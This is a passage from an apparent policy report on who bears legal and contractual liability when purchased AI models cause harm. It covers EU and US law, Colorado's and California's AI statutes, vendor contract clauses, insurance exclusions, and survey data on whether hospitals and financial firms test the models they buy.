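The fisherman whose loan application the bank refused cannot use any of these rules. Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. Under the preamble, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination should not by themselves create liability. The fisherman could try to bring a claim under the directive only if the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological injury, and the claim would then concern the tool's effect on his health, not the bad score.

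Alternatively, people can claim compensation under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for financial or other damage that a breach of the regulation caused them. The bank is responsible because it decides why and how to use the applicant's data. A startup that merely processes the data for the bank is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or ignored the bank's instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, they are jointly liable and can recover from each other.

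The startup could also face a more direct claim. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But the fisherman would still have to show a breach of the GDPR and a resulting loss, and a model's poor assessment of seasonal income is not necessarily a breach.

EU equality law bans discrimination by race or sex in services such as lending. Seasonal income is not a protected characteristic, so the fisherman would need to show more, for example that most of the area's fishing families belong to one ethnic minority and that the tool disadvantages them without good reason. The claim would normally be against the bank, since it offers the service.

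That leaves national contract and negligence law. Lenders generally have no duty to lend, and some countries, including Germany, restrict claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The fisherman's best practical remedy may be to ask the bank to reconsider. If he wins compensation, whether the bank can recover the money from the startup will depend mostly on the contract between them.

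The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims of this kind easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back.

### Negligence, product and professional liability in America

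In the United States, liability for accidents is mostly governed by state law, much of it made by judges, so the details vary by state. Three doctrines matter most when a purchased model causes harm.

| Doctrine | What the injured person must show | Buyer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Liable for careless selection, testing or use | Liable for careless training, testing or warnings |
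| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Liable if it makes or sells the product, but usually not if it only uses it | Liable for a defective component, if the court considers software a product |
| Professional liability | A professional fell below the standard of the profession | Doctors, and often their hospital | Seldom applies |

California's general negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it. A court could find that the startup should have tested its model on a wider range of patients and that the hospital should have noticed a run of missed tumours. It would then divide the blame between them. The patient has no general equivalent of the European presumptions to rely on and must find out what each did wrong, but American courts give claimants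 broad access to the other side's documents.

Under product liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness in some cases, but American courts disagree about when software is a product. They more readily treat software as a product when it is inside a physical device than when it is sold on its own. Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition* discusses whether American law will follow the European definition, which includes standalone software. A component maker is typically liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. A startup that adapts its model to a particular scanner may well meet the second condition. But federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review.

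Professional liability tends to place the loss on the buyer. Courts judge a radiologist by what a competent colleague would have done, so following the software is no defence if a competent colleague would have questioned it. Makers of medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, which also leaves more responsibility with the doctor. Courts have mostly declined to hold software developers to a professional standard.

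State law also determines how far companies are jointly liable. California voters restricted joint liability in 1986, objecting to a "deep pocket rule" that, according to *Civil Code section 1431.1*, drew wealthy defendants into lawsuits with little evidence of fault. Defendants in California can still be jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each generally owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

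A refused borrower again has fewer options, because many American courts do not award damages for purely financial losses caused by ordinary negligence. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows applicants to sue lenders for discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or age, but a vendor that only supplies a score usually does not count as a lender. An applicant who was refused a loan because of seasonal income would have to connect that income to one of the protected grounds.

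### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions, with separate duties for *developers*, such as the startup, and *deployers*, such as the bank. The law never took effect. According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

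The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the same starting date on 20 November. A US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), complained that businesses had only a non-binding promise that early enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

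The replacement drops most of the duties that would have forced companies to look for faults. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the duty of care to avoid discrimination, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments among the provisions removed. The startup must still tell the bank about the tool's intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and important updates. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain what part the tool played. A refused applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

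The act also governs who is liable for discrimination under existing state law. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. The startup is liable only to the extent that the bank used the tool in a way the startup intended, advertised or agreed to, and that the tool materially influenced the decision. If a court found a loss of $20,000 and put 60% of the fault on the startup, the startup's share would be $12,000 and the bank's $8,000. The act does not create joint liability beyond what existing law permits, so existing law would decide whether the bank had to cover a startup that could not pay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the act as ruling out joint liability, but the act's wording is narrower.

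The act limits how developers and deployers can shift these losses by contract. It voids any term that indemnifies a company for its own acts or omissions in breach of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. It does not void every indemnity, as Goodwin suggests. A startup that gave the bank the required information can still be indemnified against uses it never intended. Companies can also insure themselves. The act does not mention liability caps, though a low cap that left the bank paying for the startup's discrimination might have the same effect as a voided indemnity.

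Colorado's approach is thus nearly the opposite of the EU's small-vendor waiver, although it covers a different kind of harm. Goodwin expects companies that can't pass on the cost of their own discrimination to test their tools so they can prove they took reasonable care, even though the act no longer requires them to. This is plausible for a startup with assets to lose, but the incentive depends on the threat of a lawsuit, and applicants who face discrimination may not suspect it.

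A company that makes a component for such tools counts as a developer, but not if someone builds the component into a tool without the company's actual knowledge. The laboratory therefore has a different incentive. It may reduce its risk of liability by not asking what its customers build, whereas Cobbe, Veale and Singh recommended customer checks.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot raise the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the bank example, this applies to the laboratory, the startup and the bank.

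The section does not make any of them liable, so an injured person must still establish a claim under another law. Defendants can argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that another company was more at fault. For example, the bank could show that the startup knew its loan files contained few seasonal earners, and the startup could show that the bank ignored a written warning. Both would need records of what they told each other before the sale.

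## What vendor contracts promise and exclude

If the bank has to compensate refused applicants, its contract with the startup largely determines how much of that money it can get back. A contract can also prevent harm by requiring the vendor to run tests, disclose the results and warn of changes where the law doesn't require it. Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so most of the evidence comes from vendors' standard terms and from lawyers who advise buyers.

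### What standard terms contain

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published in 2025 by Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for other software provided as an online service. It uses data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts and has data on thousands of them.

| Term | AI vendors | Other online software |
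|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product works as documented | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | No figure |

Mack's 88% figure counts AI vendors with a liability cap of any size, though some later accounts say these vendors cap it at one month's fees. Mack gives no typical amount. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an American law firm's analysis, puts the usual cap at twelve months' fees, including indemnities. If the bank pays €250,000 a year for the scoring tool, it could recover at most €250,000, as assumed in the earlier example.

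The two 17% figures have also caused confusion, but they are separate findings, and a contract can contain either promise without the other. The low share of vendors that promise their products will perform as documented probably matters more for safety than the caps do. A cap limits what a vendor pays for breaking a promise, but a vendor that has promised nothing about performance may owe nothing.

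Mack does not say how many AI contracts were in the sample or how TermScout chose them. The figures presumably describe mostly the terms that vendors offer to everyone, which are a starting point for negotiation. These terms cannot show which clauses a large bank got the vendor to remove, what the bank gave up in return, or whether the vendor pays when a customer complains. A count of contracts may also give a startup with three clients the same weight as a lab with thousands.

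Negotiated contracts seem to differ from those in the TermScout sample. The law firm Honigman describes indemnities against intellectual property claims as standard, as does ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, but only a third of the sample had one. The lawyers may see mainly large, negotiated deals. Such an indemnity would protect a bank if a publisher sued over copied text, but not if fishermen brought claims against it.

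The evidence on negotiated deals is only anecdotal. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026) summarises two discussions with companies' in-house lawyers in Chicago in July 2026. Buyers used to ask routinely for unlimited liability if a vendor leaked confidential information, but AI vendors now resist this more. Legal arguments did not always persuade vendors, and buyers' success often depended on the size of the deal, the value of the relationship and timing. Some vendors could not answer basic questions about their own products, which can be a bigger concern than the contract terms.

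### Why vendors limit what they owe

Vendors have reason to be cautious, because the startup does not choose which applicants the bank scores and cannot make a loan officer question a strange result. According to ArentFox Schiff, AI vendors typically try to exclude outputs that result from a customer's own inputs, especially if the customer has modified the model, and may limit indemnities to intended uses. If the startup sold the tool for household loans and the bank used it on shipping companies, the startup should not have to pay for the resulting losses. But a broad exclusion for customer inputs would cover almost every score, because the bank enters the applications that the model scores.

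Vendors also argue that because AI is probabilistic, even a good model will sometimes be wrong, so a rigid warranty would be hard to apply. This is a good reason not to promise that every answer will be correct, but a weaker reason not to promise an error rate, the usual way to describe the reliability of something that sometimes fails.

Price is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, an untested tool had an expected harm of €1.2 million, almost five times the €250,000 yearly fee the bank paid. Thorough testing reduced the expected harm to €400,000, still more than the fee. A startup that accepted all of this risk would have to charge far more, and one large claim could still bankrupt it. Honigman adds that many vendors cannot insure themselves against AI failures, so they use contracts to pass the risk to their customers.

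These are reasons to limit how much a vendor pays, but they hardly excuse it from disclosing what it knows. The startup could easily tell the bank that its loan files contain few seasonal earners. For a small vendor, a low liability cap with firm duties to test and disclose may protect the bank better than a high cap the vendor could never pay.

### Doctors, hospitals and AI laboratories

American hospitals and doctors are arguing with vendors over the same clauses. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, based their advice about contracts on lawsuits rather than on contracts themselves. They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software. They thought hospitals could bargain hard because many developers wanted the hospitals' business and patient data. They suggested that hospitals require information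 on how the developer validated the model, set a minimum level of insurance, and write down who monitors the tool after launch.

Mello and Guha also suggested dividing the cost by cause. The developer would pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse. This works if a program miscalculates a dose or a nurse enters the wrong weight, but less well for a fault like the one in the scoring tool. The bank would call a low score for a fisherman an error in the output, and the startup would call it misuse of a tool built for salaried borrowers. They can settle this in advance only if the contract lists the groups the tool is suitable for.

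In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advised hospitals to negotiate contract terms that avoid disclaimers shifting liability to users. The Chicago discussions suggest that vendors have become more cautious since then, though the lawyers in those discussions did not speak for hospitals in particular.

Disclaimers can affect people who never signed them. In an Alabama case that Mello and Guha describe, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. A court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left final decisions to physicians and partly because state law did not treat the developer as a healthcare provider. The claim that the physicians should have questioned the result could go to trial. Under the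 EU's Product Liability Directive, a contract between two companies could not defeat a patient's claim this way.

According to Medical Economics (2026), vendors' broad disclaimers are standard, but in most American states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation that reaches a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review that partly discusses Italian law, makes the general point that contracts can allocate tasks but cannot remove duties that come from law or professional ethics.

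In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's biggest physicians' group, published a brief on liability for clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses can leave clinicians or their employers paying for risks that the vendor created. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) explains that the AMA objects to making physicians the last safeguard against harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment. The AMA says its framework supports "trustworthy, responsible innovation".

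In November, the American Medical Association called for laws that protect physicians who use an AI product as intended, and for laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for errors when they require a doctor to use a particular product.

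The AMA represents the doctors such laws would protect. A complete shield would weaken a doctor's reason to question a bad recommendation, just as a startup that paid for everything would weaken the bank's reason to train its loan officers. The case for a shield is stronger when a tool is compulsory, because the doctor cannot take the precaution of refusing it. The AMA itself says accountability should follow whoever is best placed to understand the risks and prevent the harm. Sometimes that will be the doctor. In the Alabama case, a physician who knew the patient's family history might have noticed that "normal" was an odd result.

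In October 2026 Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a separate "standoff" between hospitals and the large laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said hospitals are usually liable at present and worry that agents will leave protected systems and expose patient records. This is one person's account, and Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes no laboratory in reply. A laboratory would probably answer that it cannot control which records and systems a hospital connects to its agent.

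Agents make the usual clauses harder to apply. A licence may leave the final decision to a doctor, but an agent may act before anyone has reviewed what it plans to do. Anderson sees a possible solution in Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah that has bought malpractice insurance. But renewing prescriptions is a narrow task whose risks an insurer can estimate, so Doctronic's policy is little evidence of whether an AI laboratory would accept liability for an agent that can do a wide range of hospital tasks.

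### Clauses on warranties, test access and audit

Contracts divide losses, and several of their clauses also determine who tests the model and with what information. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) defines a *warranty* for AI software as a vendor's binding assurance about the system's behaviour, quality and legal compliance. In a sample clause that ArentFox Schiff takes from a recent agreement, the vendor promises a level of accuracy on measures listed in an annex, and nobody may change the annex without the customer's written consent. The vendor stays liable for outputs below that level even though the customer makes the clinical decisions.

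A warranty that covers only overall accuracy can hide poor performance for a small group of borrowers. Suppose the startup warrants that the tool will correctly predict repayment for 90% of borrowers. Nine in ten borrowers draw a salary, and the tool is right about 94% of them. The rest earn seasonally from fishing and farming, and the tool is right about only 74% of them. Overall accuracy is still 92%, so the startup has kept its promise.

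The bank therefore needs a separate threshold for seasonal earners and a minimum number of them to test. If it tests 100 and the tool is right about 80, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus eight percentage points. With 400 cases, it falls to about four. A contract that specifies the measure, the data and the date of the test leaves less to dispute. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* lists unenforceable performance guarantees among the problems hospitals face when they buy AI.

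The remedy needs the same care. Mack mentions service credits, which are discounts on future fees, and retraining the model. Credits compensate the bank for poor service but don't fix the model for the next fisherman who applies.

To check a warranty, the bank needs *test access*, which is permission to run the tool on its own past loans before it commits. It also needs the startup's results for different groups of borrowers. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that health systems negotiate for this kind of subgroup evidence, and says that good oversight does not require unrestricted access to source code. The bank would learn little from source code about how the model treats seasonal earners, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from data.

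The bank's access to test the model conflicts with the broad data rights that most AI vendors claim. If the startup may train its model on whatever the bank sends, it could train on the bank's test loans, which would inflate the next result. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises healthcare buyers to consider barring vendors from using their data to train, benchmark or improve models without express permission. A complete ban here would deprive the startup of data on the kind of borrower missing from its own records. The bank could instead release one set of old loans for training and keep another for tests.

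An *audit clause* lets the buyer or an independent expert inspect records after launch. Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. For the scoring tool, the log should link each score to the model version that produced it. Without that link, the bank could not tell whether approvals among fishing families fell because of an update or a bad season. European banks must already obtain audit rights for critical services, but the right to inspect a vendor's security may not include the right to examine its model's error rates.

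### Clauses on changes, incidents and exit

ArentFox Schiff's sample agreement requires the vendor to get the customer's written approval before changing or adding a language model. A startup that builds on an AI lab's model may be unable to keep this promise, because the lab can retire the old version.

Advance notice is more realistic, if it leaves enough time. Suppose the laboratory gives the startup 90 days' notice and the startup needs 60 days to fine-tune and test the replacement. The bank then has 30 days for validation. If the bank needs 45, the startup must work faster or get longer notice from the laboratory, and it is better to find this out before signing. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* also recommends a right to return to the previous version where feasible. Here, that right would last only as long as the laboratory kept the previous version running.

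Models can become less accurate even if nobody changes them, because the people they assess change. Engineers call this *drift*. The fertility paper lists two questions for every hospital contract: who monitors drift, and who validates updates before staff use them. ArentFox Schiff finds that some agreements also require the parties to review indemnities after a material update.

*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians to check what a contract requires about notice of incidents and model changes. The definition of an incident matters, because a clause that covers only security breaches would not oblige the startup to tell the bank that another lender had found odd scores for seasonal workers. The bank would want to hear about any suspected pattern of wrong scores at other customers, without their names, and would have to tell the startup about any it suspected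 in its own scores.

Startups also pass on terms they have accepted from their suppliers. Under ChatGPT's terms, as summarised in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of facts, to check its accuracy for their purpose, and to use it at their own risk. If the laboratory's business terms are similar, the startup has to check the accuracy of the base model's output for lending, and may ask the bank to check the scores. The laboratory and the startup can then each point to a contract that makes its customer responsible for checking.

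The available compensation also shrinks along the chain. Suppose the startup pays the laboratory €60,000 a year and the laboratory caps its liability at twelve months' fees. If a fault in the base model caused €40 million of harm, the startup could recover no more than €60,000 from the laboratory. The bank should therefore read the upstream terms before relying on the startup's promises. Vendors can often revise online terms without the customer's consent. The lawyers in Chicago discussed attaching a dated copy to the contract or ruling out changes that make the customer materially worse off. Either would bind the startup but not the laboratory. The written agreements required by Article 25(4) of the AI Act could eventually help the startup get more information from its upstream suppliers.

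The last of these clauses covers leaving the vendor. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends contractual rights to pause or disable a tool, end the contract and move to another service. The practical ability to leave matters as much as the right, because a bank that has dismissed its human assessors cannot easily switch the tool off. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* also recommends requiring the vendor to help when the contract ends, and the fertility paper warns that clinics often cannot retrieve data once it has gone into a company's training process. A startup may also go bankrupt, leaving nobody to help. The bank should keep its own copies of scores and logs, and a simpler way of assessing loans.

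Buyers do not always use the rights they obtain. The Chicago lawyers reported that attention tends to decline after signing and companies often have no clear process for checking whether a vendor keeps its commitments. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* finds that few agreements contain proper monitoring requirements.

### How car makers assign safety work

The car industry divides such tasks more systematically. Car makers buy brakes, sensors and control units from suppliers, and a dangerous fault may come from either company's work or from the way the parts fit together. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore requires a *development interface agreement* when a customer and a supplier share the development of a safety-related part. The agreement specifies which party performs each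 safety activity, what evidence the parties review and which documents they exchange.

Before the purchase, the car maker assesses whether the supplier can develop the part safely. Each company then appoints a safety manager, and the two companies agree how to adapt the standard's steps to their project. They list the activities, such as analysing hazards, testing software and checking the finished part in the vehicle, and name who is responsible for each. They also agree how to share safety targets and report problems. Many companies use a grid to show who is responsible for each activity, who approves the result, who supports the work and whom to inform or consult.

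ISO 26262 also covers parts that a supplier develops without a particular car in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever builds the part into a car must check that those assumptions hold. A general-purpose AI model is comparable, but it can have thousands of uses, so the assumptions are much harder to write down than those for a brake sensor.

The next table applies the idea to the bank's scoring tool. It shows the duties that the law already assigns, and relies on the contract to assign the rest.

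| Task | Does the work | Helps | Accepts the result | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking training data | Startup for the loan files, laboratory for its own data | Bank describes its borrowers | Bank | Number of borrowers by type of income; laboratory's data summary |
| 2. Testing the base model | Laboratory | Startup probes it from outside | Startup | Laboratory's documentation; startup's results |
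| 3. Testing the fine-tuned model | Startup | Bank supplies past loans and shares the cost | Bank or an independent tester | Error rates for each group |
| 4. Local validation | Bank | Startup gives test access and lists weak points | Bank's validation team | Validation report |
| 5. Testing with staff | Bank | Startup supplies examples of bad scores | Bank | How often loan officers caught them |
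| 6. Monitoring | Bank for repayments, startup for logs | Each gives the other its data | Both safety managers | Quarterly comparison of scores and outcomes |
| 7. Handling updates | Startup | Laboratory gives notice; bank repeats its validation | Bank, before the switch | Description of the change; new test results |
| 8. Reporting incidents | Whoever finds the fault tells the others at once | All three supply records | Bank and startup, each for its own reports | Versions, affected applicants and planned repair |

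The most useful row for the bank is probably local validation, which the AI Act does not explicitly require the bank to do. The row on training data could expose the seasonal-income fault before anyone runs a test, because a startup that has to count the borrowers in its data by type of income would notice the gap.

The laboratory would not sign this agreement, so its entries are reliable only where its contract with the startup supports them. If that contract does not require notice of updates, the bank and the startup should cross out the laboratory's entry and decide how they will detect changes themselves. They would then know about the accountability gap before the bank bought the tool.

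Companies can divide safety work more easily for car parts than for AI models. Engineers can specify when a brake controller must act and test whether it does, but nobody can write a complete specification for a fair judgment of creditworthiness. A development interface agreement also doesn't settle who pays for harm, so the companies must do that elsewhere in their contract.

### What a small vendor's indemnity is worth

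Even if the startup agrees to indemnify the bank for claims that its tool causes, the wording may greatly narrow that promise. In another sample clause from ArentFox Schiff, the customer indemnifies the vendor only for claims that arise "directly and solely" from the customer's inputs or data. With the same limit, the startup's promise would rarely apply, because the bank's data contribute to every score. Many contracts also exclude *consequential damages*, losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost profits. Honigman advises buyers to exempt third parties' claims over AI outputs from that exclusion. In the EU, a device maker may have waived all recourse against a small software vendor.

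A well-drafted indemnity still depends on the vendor's ability to pay. If the bank must pay applicants €40 million and the startup has €3 million in assets, those assets would cover less than a tenth of the bank's loss.

| Startup's indemnity | Insurance that covers the claim | Most the bank can recover | Share of its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | €3 million | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | €10 million | €13 million | 32.5% |
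| Capped at a year's fees | None or €10 million | €250,000 | 0.6% |

Even the best of these figures may be too high, because a fault in a model can harm all of a vendor's customers at once. If five banks suffered the same loss and the insurer would pay at most €10 million in total in a year, each bank would recover about €2.6 million.

The startup's insurance may not cover the claim. The most relevant kind is *technology errors and omissions* insurance, which covers a technology supplier for mistakes that cost its customers money. According to Honigman, these policies often exclude losses from false AI output, intellectual property infringement and disclosure of data through outputs, although coverage varies by policy and jurisdiction. The policy's wording would determine whether an unfairly low credit score counts as false output.

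In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective from 2026. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". Several major insurers have adopted these or similar terms. The exclusions matter more to the company selling X-ray software than to the bank, since a missed tumour, unlike a refused loan, is a bodily injury. Some policies for company directors now also exclude AI claims.

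The buyer's own insurance may not fill the gap. Honigman says that technology errors and omissions policies are for companies that supply technology, not those that use it, and that cyber insurance concentrates on data breaches and network security. Professional liability policies may exclude claims arising from reliance on another company's AI. Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses. Much of the firm's evidence comes from a report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker with a commercial interest in demand for new cover.

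ArentFox Schiff recommends that a healthcare buyer have itself named as an additional insured on the vendor's policies, so that it can claim under them directly. Honigman warns that this common precaution gives false comfort if the policies exclude AI. Both law firms recommend reviewing the coverage, but Honigman's warning matters more when the vendor is a startup with few assets. A bank buying from such a startup should read the exclusions and not just accept a certificate that a policy exists.

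Some insurers now sell separate AI policies or add AI cover to existing ones, but these products are new and many vendors have not bought them. If insurers will not cover a startup at a price it can afford, the AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance would keep it out of the market, much as a high minimum asset requirement would. If insurers do cover it and charge less for tested models, the startup would have a reason to test even though it has few assets to lose. The bank could encourage testing by requiring AI cover as a condition of purchase and offering the insurer its local validation results.

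## Surveys of who tests purchased models

Regulation and contracts give buyers reasons to test the models they buy. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from surveys in which hospitals and financial firms describe their own practice. American hospitals have answered the most precise questions, so their answers give the best available estimate of how often buyers validate models locally.

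### What American hospitals report

The American Hospital Association invites every hospital in the country to take part in a survey on information technology, which the chief information officer usually fills in. The 2023 and 2024 rounds covered *predictive models*, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated for accuracy, and what share for bias, using data from their own hospital or health system. They could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

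In a January 2025 paper in the journal Health Affairs, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers. The data covered 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

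These figures depend heavily on what counts as evaluating. In the same 2023 round, 80% of hospitals with models had checked at least a few of them for accuracy, and 73% had checked at least a few for bias. The figures fall to 63% and 44% if only hospitals that checked most or all of their models count, so Nong and colleagues very probably used this stricter definition, which *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses explicitly. The stricter definition is also a better indication of whether a newly purchased model gets tested, because the looser one includes hospitals that test only their sepsis model.

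By 2024, more hospitals were checking most of their models. The table gives the answers of hospitals that used predictive models that year.

| Share of models evaluated on own data | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| None (the remainder) | about 3% | about 5% | about 3% |

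Very few hospitals said they did no testing. Most of those that did not report testing did not know whether anyone had done it. That may partly reflect who filled in the survey, since 45% of hospitals did not list a senior technology executive among those accountable for evaluating models. About three-quarters named more than one person or group as accountable, and 13% selected all five options. The vendor was not an option, so the answers cannot show how many hospitals leave evaluation to the vendor.

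The true rates are probably lower. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, down from 58% the year before. Analysts gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded least, but they could not correct for careful hospitals being more likely to respond. If the hospitals that didn't respond checked for bias at half the rate of those that did, the overall rate would be about 43%, rather than the 57% in the table.

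The survey also did not define "evaluated". The question specified the hospital's own data, so a hospital that had only read the vendor's report should have answered "none", but some may have counted it. Others may have let the vendor run the test and send them the result. A check of 50 patient records also counts the same as a check of 50,000. If the bank in the example ran the scoring tool on 100 old loans, about ten of them to seasonal earners, it could truthfully say it had evaluated the tool on its own data, but it would have learned almost nothing about fishing families.

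### Resources and the origin of the model

Testing varies more with a hospital's ownership and connections than with its size. The next table shows the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their predictive models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
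| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Like the regional bank, an independent hospital has no parent organisation to test models for it. Independent hospitals made no progress on testing between 2023 and 2024, while hospitals that belong to systems improved quickly. The gap between them grew from 22 to 35 percentage points for accuracy testing and from 16 to 31 for bias testing. Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive models, compared with 86% of system members, which limits the number of patients affected.

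Healthcare Dive reports that in the Nong study, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models on their own data. In a University of Minnesota summary, Nong says this is because many well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, whereas poorer ones buy "off the shelf" products that may not suit their patients.

The figures for small hospitals probably overstate what they do themselves. In 2024, 44% of *critical access hospitals*, remote hospitals with about 25 beds at most, said they used self-developed models. Few such hospitals employ anyone who could build a model, so most were presumably describing one made by their parent system. The question about testing also counted evaluations that used data from the "health system", so a rural hospital could report a local evaluation that its parent had carried out mainly on patients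 in a distant city.

Nong and colleagues found less local testing at hospitals that relied on outside developers and more at those that built models themselves. This may not mean that hospitals test purchased models less than their own, because each hospital gave one answer for all its models and many mix their sources. In 2024, 80% used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 52% used models from another outside developer and 50% used their own. The difference may instead arise because hospitals that employ data scientists test all their models well, including those they buy. The association would have to ask about each model separately to distinguish between these explanations.

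The survey also provides little information about startups, because its category of "third-party developer" would cover both a company of thirty people and Microsoft. It distinguishes only one supplier, the market leader in electronic health records. Among that company's customers, 80% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. The company may make testing easier for its customers, or it may sell to hospitals that would test anyway. If it does make testing easier, a startup would struggle to do the same, because it would have to spread the cost of building test software over fewer customers.

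Nong and colleagues found more local evaluation at hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks than at those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. According to Fierce Healthcare, they suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk. Billing was the fastest-growing use between 2023 and 2024, when the share of hospitals with predictive models that used them for billing rose from 36% to 61%. Among those that got none of their models from their records supplier, the share rose by 60 percentage points to 73%, though decisions by a few large hospital systems may account for part of the increase.

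None of these figures covers generative AI, which is now in wider use than predictive AI at American hospitals, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A generated summary of a patient's record is harder to check than a risk score, because there is no single outcome to compare the summary with. The rise in testing between 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence that hospitals test these newer products.

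### What British financial firms know about the systems they buy

The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey found that third parties supplied a third of all AI uses. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported a "partial understanding" of their AI and 34% a "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. However, each firm gave one rating for all its AI, built or bought, so the survey has no separate figure for purchased systems.

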